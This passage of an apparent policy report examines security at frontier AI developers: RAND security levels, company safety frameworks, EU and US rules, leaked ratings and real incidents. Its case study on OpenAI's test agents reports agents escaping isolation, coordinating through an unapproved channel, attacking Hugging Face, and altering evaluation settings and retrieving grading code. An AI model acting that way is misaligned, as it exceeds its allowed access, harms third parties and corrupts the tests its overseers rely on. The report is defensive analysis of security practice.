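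Experts in the study of algorithmic insights differed in emphasis, but they generally agreed that strong security was needed and that the higher levels would be expensive and disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption. The Task Force recommends preparing for the higher levels now and deciding later whether to adopt them. This is sensible for buildings and chips, which take years to plan, although the developer pays for a shielded building even if it never uses the shielding.

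### Companies that help write the rules

The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others. Many of RAND's interviewees also worked for AI companies. Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, according to the firm's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Thiergart and colleagues thank two other Irregular staff. AI companies might prefer rules they already meet, and security firms might prefer ones that create work for them.

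There is still a good case for involving AI companies, because outsiders know little about how they train their models, and companies would probably ignore a standard that made training impossible. The contributors also include a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, and Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The draft is hardly lenient, since it calls for windowless rooms and a disconnected network, which would make companies' work harder.

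Industry influence could matter more where the draft leaves choices to developers. Each developer sets its own bandwidth cap and decides which actions need two people's approval. Its own security staff can certify that its secure rooms meet the requirements, though Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. The draft says the cap must make theft infeasible within an acceptable time, but the developer decides what is acceptable. A developer that chose 1 gigabit per second for a one-terabyte model could point to a hardware-enforced cap, but a thief could still take the model in an afternoon. An independent body could prevent this by setting a minimum time that theft must take, such as 90 days, and letting each developer calculate the cap for its own models.

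## What AI developers promise, what rules require and how reviewers rate them

RAND's security levels are not binding by themselves. An outsider can complain that a developer has fallen short of a level only if the developer has promised to meet it or a government requires it. Some promises and rules list safeguards, some name the attackers those safeguards should stop, and some only oblige a developer to describe its security in its own words. An auditor can check a list of safeguards by inspection, but testing a claim about attackers requires someone to imitate them. A developer can satisfy a duty to describe its security with any honest description, even one that shows the security is weak.

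Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four joined later. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. The policies typically set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger protection once a model crosses one.

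### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the two differ greatly on security.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
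|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

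ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that Anthropic defined for itself. It is not the same as RAND's SL3.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column alone because, if one developer stopped work to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument is about pausing development, but a version of it applies to theft. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each independently has a 50% chance of losing its weights. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is 87.5%. That falls only to 77.5% if one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, but to 27% if all three do. The argument is much weaker for a developer whose model is well ahead of the others, because a thief who wants that model cannot get it anywhere else.

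The last row of the table also contains a mismatch. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not significantly help even groups backed by "top-tier states", and estimates that this would take roughly SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop a state's standard operations, and a state would surely give top priority to stealing a model that can automate AI research, which would take SL5 to stop. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attacker, so its own reasoning could lead to a higher level than SL4.

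### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed the attackers that ASL-3 security is meant to stop: criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic in particular, on the grounds that the model should not make them much more dangerous than they already were. That judgement about harm is reasonable but incomplete, because a state that steals a model can pass it on or lose control of it.

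Version 2.2 also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote classed employees as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights, so the exclusion covered the people best placed to steal the weights. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders.

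An auditor applying the new footnote could pass a system even if an engineer with access to the weights could steal them. This would not be dishonest, since Anthropic published the exclusion and recorded it in a list of changes. The developer chooses what its threat model excludes, and those exclusions determine how demanding it is.

Anthropic also named controls in October 2024, when it described the security it planned for ASL-3. Access to the weights would be temporary and require approval from several people. Staff computers would run only approved software. Fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. Outside testers would simulate attacks by insiders and through suppliers, and Anthropic would use threat intelligence to improve the alarms on important files. The list combines the two approaches much as RAND's levels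 do, but Anthropic called it non-binding and said it had left out sensitive details.

Promises with numbers in them are easier to enforce. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A promise of security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is too vague for anyone to show in the same way that a developer had missed it.

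The current policy relies more on outside readers. Anthropic publishes risk reports, with some redactions, that assess the dangers its models pose and its defences against them. It also publishes security goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. Once a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, at least one disinterested outside expert must review the report. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewer, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one.

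Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after a complete rewrite in February 2026. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise first needs to know which version applied at the time.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, emphasises controls. For models with high capabilities, it lists kinds of safeguard that include layered defences, access management, secure software development and outside audits. The list also includes threat modelling, but OpenAI does not commit to stopping any specified class of attacker. If a model reached the framework's highest threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An outside auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a process for each item on the list, but to judge whether a criminal group or a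 foreign intelligence service could get past them, the auditor would have to decide what capabilities to assume the attacker has.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND defines each level by the attackers it is meant to stop, so a reader can look up which attackers each recommendation covers. SL2 covers a single capable hacker with $10,000, but not criminal groups, insiders or states. Like Anthropic's SL4, these are recommendations for the whole field, and Google DeepMind is cautious about promising to follow them if others do not.

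Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagree about how dangerous the theft of a weapons-capable model would be. For a model that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, two steps above the level in Google DeepMind's framework for biological risks. Some of the gap exists because their thresholds are worded differently. Even so, a regulator who copied Anthropic's framework would require defences against 100 state specialists, rather than the one hacker assumed under Google DeepMind's.

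xAI promised less. In the framework it published in August 2025, it said that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This does name an attacker, and by implication leaves out every state. But "motivated" says nothing about skill or money, and xAI did not say which controls it relied on or who had tested them. The sentence would be true of a company that can stop a bored teenager and also of one that can stop an organised criminal group.

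### What the developers' certificates cover

The developers' certificates differ much less than their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both list SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for their business services, and Anthropic added ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, in January 2025. Google holds all three, mainly for its cloud business. xAI advertises a SOC 2 report for its business service.

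Customers ask for these documents to find out whether a supplier protects their data, so the documents mostly cover the service those customers buy. A developer could extend the scope to its training cluster. An outsider can find out whether it has by asking for the scope statement, which is more informative than a compliance logo on its website.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that an internal risk council would follow an approach "aligned with ISO 27001 standard". A company can align itself with a standard without the outside assessment that certification requires.

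### The European code asks for attackers and controls

The security part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to joining the two approaches. A developer that signs it must first define a security goal that specifies which attackers the developer's safeguards are meant to stop. These must include at least outsiders not backed by a state, and insiders. The developer must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities, so a more capable model calls for a more ambitious goal.

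The code then lists safeguards, grouped by objective. Developers should keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights, raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and review at least every six months who and what can access them. The code also lists measures against insiders, models that try to copy themselves out, and tampering with training data. A developer may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer with no register of its weights must show some other way of accounting for every copy. Allowing substitutes addresses much of the complaint that fixed lists go out of date, and inspectors still have something definite to ask about.

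The minimum goal is weakest on state attackers, which it covers only under the general heading of other attackers the developer expects. A developer that expects no state attack could therefore leave them out. The security commitment also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires all providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that fail. Following the code is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must satisfy the Commission another way.

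### American state laws ask for a description

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers threats to unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders. Each developer decides how capable to assume those people are. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

The duty to follow a published framework constrains developers, but it also encourages them to word the framework cautiously. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop state hackers. Anthropic states that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a shortfall against its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. Readers need the compliance documents to find out what Anthropic is legally bound to do.

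SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. Under this rule, a developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, although this kind of theft matters most for the developer's security and is the kind other developers would most want to hear about.

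In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already followed with its RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought the Act close to California's law. It also requires developers to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The Act puts a new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, which already enforces detailed security rules for banks. The regulator's staff know how to inspect a security programme, but may know little about training clusters.

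### Guidance against the developer's own agents

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. It addresses threats from the developer's own AI, specifically significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break the limits its operator has set. If an outsider tricks an agent with planted instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the document mostly leaves outside attackers to other guidance.

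The ten practices are voluntary, and many of the detailed steps under them refer to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework:

| Step | Related entry in the Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|
| Give agents only the access that their tasks need | Managing access permissions |
| Find and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights | Assessing risks; protecting networks |
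| Be able to block or shut down an agent quickly | Containing incidents |
| Test the safeguards with human and AI attackers before relying on them | Learning from security tests |
| Tell agents clearly what their task does and does not include | None |

Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has secured a company against human intruders. The exception is the last row, because clear instructions are not a control used against human intruders. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit badly configured systems. This threat model affects how strictly developers should apply existing controls. For example, a forgotten password that a human intruder might overlook for a year is a more urgent problem when thousands of agents are trying things inside the same network.

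Developers can use many of the same safeguards against foreign spies and against AI agents that copy their own weights. A hardware cap on outbound data slows both equally, but background checks on staff do nothing to stop an AI agent.

Britain has chosen to persuade developers for now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. It says AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that more of the danger now arises during development, before release. The institute is not seeking to mandate anything, but it hopes the resulting best practice will later inform formal standards.

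The institute could not do so anyway, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, weak controls on training and internal use, and no compulsory reporting of incidents. The committee wants laws to close these gaps. It also notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, so a British law on training clusters would reach few of the clusters used to train them.

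In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal framework that builds on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 21 October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to "secure the systems they control". OpenAI had good reason to raise the subject, since its own agents had compromised parts of its research infrastructure earlier in the year. The proposals have no legal force. Such a general duty would improve on SB 53 by covering training infrastructure as well as weights, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much security to require and against which attackers.

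### What an outsider could check

Legal force and openness to inspection do not always go together. The European code gives officials a great deal to examine but the public little, while California's law does roughly the reverse.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What the public can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | Whether risk reports and graded goals appear; which attackers the company excludes | Whether the safeguards exist and work |
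| EU code | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Who has signed; any summary that a developer publishes | The full security goal and the evidence, which go to EU officials |
| SB 53 | In force | Whether a framework exists, and how specific it is | Redacted passages; whether staff follow the framework |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing yet | Everything until then |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Any incident that a developer chooses to make public | Whether a developer follows the guidance at all |

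None of these would let the public learn whether one engineer acting alone can copy the weights. Developers have a fair reason to keep some details private, because a full account of a security gap would help a thief. But a yes-or-no answer from an independent tester, given after the developer had fixed the problem, would reveal very little to a thief.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic against their likely attackers. The reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The fullest account is Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter were the source for the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who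 has studied both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' security spending does not match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require them to do more.

News outlets repeated the rating with small differences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places both companies at or just below SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may not be able to keep out a criminal group. In both accounts, the companies are at least one full level short of what RAND considers necessary against a state.

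Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because a reviewer without access cannot try to copy a dummy model or check whether a second person really has to approve. The reviewer has to rely on published documents, interviews and other available sources. The rating could be too low if Anthropic has good defences that it does not disclose, or too high if the defences it describes in public do not work. No outside reviewer could be precise enough to place a company "just below" a level.

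The dispute hardly matters for state attackers, though, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It placed sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days "out of scope". It also said that no frontier developer can stop these attackers, and that it is spending heavily to be able to do so itself. This is better evidence than the leaked ratings, because Anthropic can see its own systems and has little to gain by making them sound worse than they are. Its claim about other developers deserves less weight, since it cannot see their systems. Anthropic has released several more capable models since Opus 4 came out in May 2025.

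The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is also consistent with the disputed part of the rating. A company that does not claim to stop its most capable insiders does not fully meet RAND's definition of SL3, regardless of what the reviewers could see. OpenAI has made no comparable admission, so its rating is supported only by the reviews and Rosen.

Anthropic's self-assessment is frank, but it has already needed one correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. The original report had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. A few contractors on those platforms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's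 most capable. This access remained possible for several weeks until someone outside the company alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors gained use of the models, which is much less than obtaining a copy of the weights. But they were people with ordinary access to a system that the threat assessment had left out, not elite state hackers. An inventory of every system that can reach a model, of the kind auditors ask for, might have prevented that omission.

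Meanwhile, the potential gain from stealing AI models has grown. In the week of the ratings, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten today's encryption. A state that stole the models behind those discoveries might be able to repeat them.

Both companies could replace the leaked ratings with better ones. OpenAI announced on 2 November that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would join its staff in using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. That is the right kind of test, but OpenAI chose the firm, and the announcement includes praise for OpenAI from the firm's chief executive. Under the European rules for banks, an authority would have checked the choice of testers and reviewed the plan. Anthropic says the reviewers lacked access, and it could answer that objection by giving the access to RAND or a government-approved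 tester and publishing the level they arrive at. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that voluntary cooperation in Britain does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company's assessment differs from a public one.

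## What security incidents at AI developers show

Expert scores and simulated attacks are predictions about how someone might get at a developer's models and systems. Real incidents help test those predictions, although few are public. This section covers eight cases from 2022 to 2026. For each, it describes what the intruder took or reached, the route they used, whether NIST's catalogue already had a control for that route, and whether knowledge of attackers would have pointed to it beforehand.

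None of the eight incidents is a confirmed theft of model weights. The intruders mostly reached designs, conversations, test systems, software tools, and the models' answers.

### Two thousand pages in a personal account

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began stealing from it in 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Prosecutors said he took information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023.

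His methods were simple. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there. An auditor reading only the entry records would have found nothing wrong. NIST's high baseline includes comparing such records with computer logs, which might have shown him in two countries on the same day.

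In early December 2023, Google noticed Ding uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held, though he still had the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google officials learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Google uncovered his earlier months of uploads only after learning about this outside business.

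A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The theft counts stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison. By October Ding was appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes, and the US government had sanctioned his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor.

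The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This reflects worse on Google's defences, because getting past them did not take a foreign intelligence service. A developer could have guarded against the thefts with controls from NIST's baselines, such as restricting where work computers can send data and monitoring for unusual account use.

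A bandwidth cap on the weight store would have made no difference, because Ding's files were small and were not weights.

### The intrusion that OpenAI kept to itself

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's latest technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

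How the hacker got in is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell which control failed, if any did. The hacker found design details in a staff forum. RAND, in its study of algorithmic insights, says companies should divide this kind of secret into compartments.

Former employees describe a similar problem with OpenAI's code. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use AI agents to search it.

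OpenAI replied that it holds its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls. The complaint therefore concerns training infrastructure more than weights. Least privilege, the rule that staff get only the access their work needs, is in NIST's moderate and high baselines, and a company can apply it without intelligence about foreign spies. The obstacle seems to have been pressure to move quickly, as some of the staff who complained concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. One source said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

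### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, a specialist OpenAI team sweeping an executive conference room for listening devices found one plugged into the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI determined it was installed around 28 September. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted.

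According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to use the room, but cameras recorded him near it about half a dozen times in September. He had also asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) explains that the room itself had no camera until OpenAI added one after finding the recorder. On 5 October the new camera recorded him going in and looking behind the television.

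*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) calls that return visit a continued breakdown in security. It may have been, but OpenAI was also coordinating with the FBI at the time, and footage of him looking for the device helped the prosecution. The first visit is the clearer failure, because someone without permission entered a room where executives discussed research and strategy, and NIST includes physical access control in all its baselines.

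Nobody has shown that anything leaked, and OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a way of sending data that evades monitoring. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes it as a $14 development board. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a cheap board can run elaborate software.

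The evidence for a state's involvement is also disputed. A member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with Alfozan and wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia, AsiaOne reports. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer's motion for release said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A magistrate released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors then asked to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports a hearing date of 3 December.

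Knowledge of attackers helped OpenAI in this case. NIST's catalogue includes sweeps for listening devices, but none of its three baselines requires them, so a company usually adds them because it expects someone to plant a bug. A standard for AI developers could require sweeps and specify how often to do them. If a spy plants a device on a random day and every sweep finds any device present, the device stays in place for an average of about 15 days with monthly sweeps, or three or four days with weekly sweeps.

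Intelligence would have been much less useful for identifying the suspect. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* had already publicly described how staff at another San Francisco company allegedly passed users' private information to Saudi officials. But a developer cannot sensibly treat every employee with ties to a country as a suspect, and even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose one of 4,000 employees is a spy, and a warning sign flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 40 honest people, so any one flagged person has only about a 2% chance of being the spy. Locking the door protects the room without anyone having to identify the spy.

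### Applicants under false names

In the filing before its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic said that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on people after it has hired them. Anthropic does not mention a theft or a successful applicant in the quoted passage, so this is evidence of attempts only.

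The US government has warned since 2022 that North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its model, Claude, to get and keep such jobs at large American companies.

All of NIST's baselines require employers to screen staff before giving them access, but a basic check may not be enough. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a North Korean who had used a stolen American identity to pass a background check and several video interviews. The background check was accurate, but it described the person whose identity had been stolen. To catch such an impostor, an employer needs to know how the scheme works and add steps to counter it, such as meeting new staff in person before giving them a laptop. An auditor can then confirm that the meeting took place.

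### Recruiting from the other side

AI developers have responded to these threats by hiring people who used to work in intelligence. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs for hires into counterintelligence roles:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
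| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The companies have also recruited former senior intelligence officials. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, has been on OpenAI's board since 2024, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

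The job advertisements combine compliance-based and threat-intelligence-driven security. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes OpenAI's search for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would look for threats before they cause an incident, and would also carry out the reviews of hardware, software and suppliers that many compliance standards require. Anthropic wants a threat intelligence engineer to track groups that attack AI companies and cloud servers.

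Former officials know how spies recruit people and which precautions frustrate spies most. They cannot bring their old employers' current secrets, so a developer still depends on governments for warnings of particular operations. The hiring numbers show that companies think this knowledge is worth paying for, but they do not yet show that it has prevented a theft.

Some other precautions are physical. Constantin describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI's offices, and a Meta building for its most advanced AI research that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These are ordinary access controls, regardless of who recommended them. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers drew a similarly ordinary lesson from the recorder, which is that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can reach.

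Security teams have most difficulty with their own bosses. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that companies should give colleagues a way to intervene when an executive will not listen. An intelligence team that reports to that executive can hardly do this alone, so a written rule that such warnings go straight to the board would help.

### Copying a model through its answers

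Someone who cannot steal a model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

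This comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have in a few weeks. A limit on each account would have missed most of the copying or blocked many real customers too. Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts through their IP addresses, payment patterns and other traces, sometimes with help from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day, so a yearly review would have been too slow.

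The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and RAND's 2024 study had already covered the method, which is to extract a model through its public interface. NIST's baselines require companies to manage and monitor accounts, but a developer following such general controls would not know to look for thousands of unremarkable accounts with a common purpose unless it also knew what the attacker was trying to do.

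The copiers got material for an imitation, but not the weights. An imitation may reproduce some of a model's abilities but none of the details of how the developer built it.

### A library that everyone used

Like nearly all software companies, AI developers rely on free software packages written by strangers. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a programming library downloaded tens of millions of times a week, and published versions containing malicious code. Those versions were available for about three hours. Google's researchers linked the attack to a North Korean group.

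In that time, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded one of them. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. With the certificate, an attacker could have passed off a malicious program as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained it, found no sign that they had reached user data or OpenAI's technology, and replaced the certificate as a precaution. Users had to update their Mac applications.

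OpenAI attributed the problem to a misconfiguration. Its process identified a software component by a label whose contents could change, instead of by an exact version, and used newly released packages without waiting. A one-day wait would have kept the malicious code out. All of NIST's baselines include configuration settings and supply chain controls, although NIST does not specify these two settings.

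Threat intelligence analysts could have warned of the general danger, since attackers had hijacked many such packages in the previous year, but they could hardly have predicted that Axios would be hijacked. The waiting period works without such a prediction because it gives other people time to notice that a package is malicious.

The contractors who misused Anthropic's models also gained access through peripheral systems, the company's rating platforms. Managing access keys and listing every system that can reach a model are baseline controls.

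### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. The evaluation organisation METR found in its August investigation that about 1,200 of them had communicated with one another through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

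According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code. The incident therefore involved tampering as well as theft. If agents can read or change how a test is graded, the developer cannot trust the results and has to repeat the work. The incident also led to an outside investigation and a lawsuit against OpenAI by California, which alleged in November that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. US agencies wrote their October guidance after this and similar incidents.

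All of NIST's baselines require boundary protection, so an auditor would have asked whether the test environment was separate from other networks. But a boundary that passes an audit and contains ordinary software may not hold against hundreds of agents searching it for gaps. Threat-intelligence analysts study outsiders and disloyal staff, so their reports on criminal groups or foreign intelligence services would not have led OpenAI to expect an attack that began inside its own test.

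California's lawyers have a point, however. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might cheat on tests or escape their limits, and a test of hacking ability gives a model the tools to probe its surroundings and a reason to do so. Those warnings came from AI research, which neither auditors nor threat-intelligence teams normally consult.

### The eight cases compared

In the last column of the table, "listed control" means that a properly working control from one of NIST's baselines would probably have prevented the incident. "Knowledge" means that the baseline controls were too general and the developer needed to understand the attacker's method.

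| Case | What the intruder took or reached | Route | Relevant controls | Would intelligence have pointed to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages on chips and training systems | Uploads to a personal account | Information flow enforcement; monitoring for atypical use | In general: engineers are known targets for recruitment | Listed control |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | Not public | Least privilege, perhaps | Unclear | Cannot tell |
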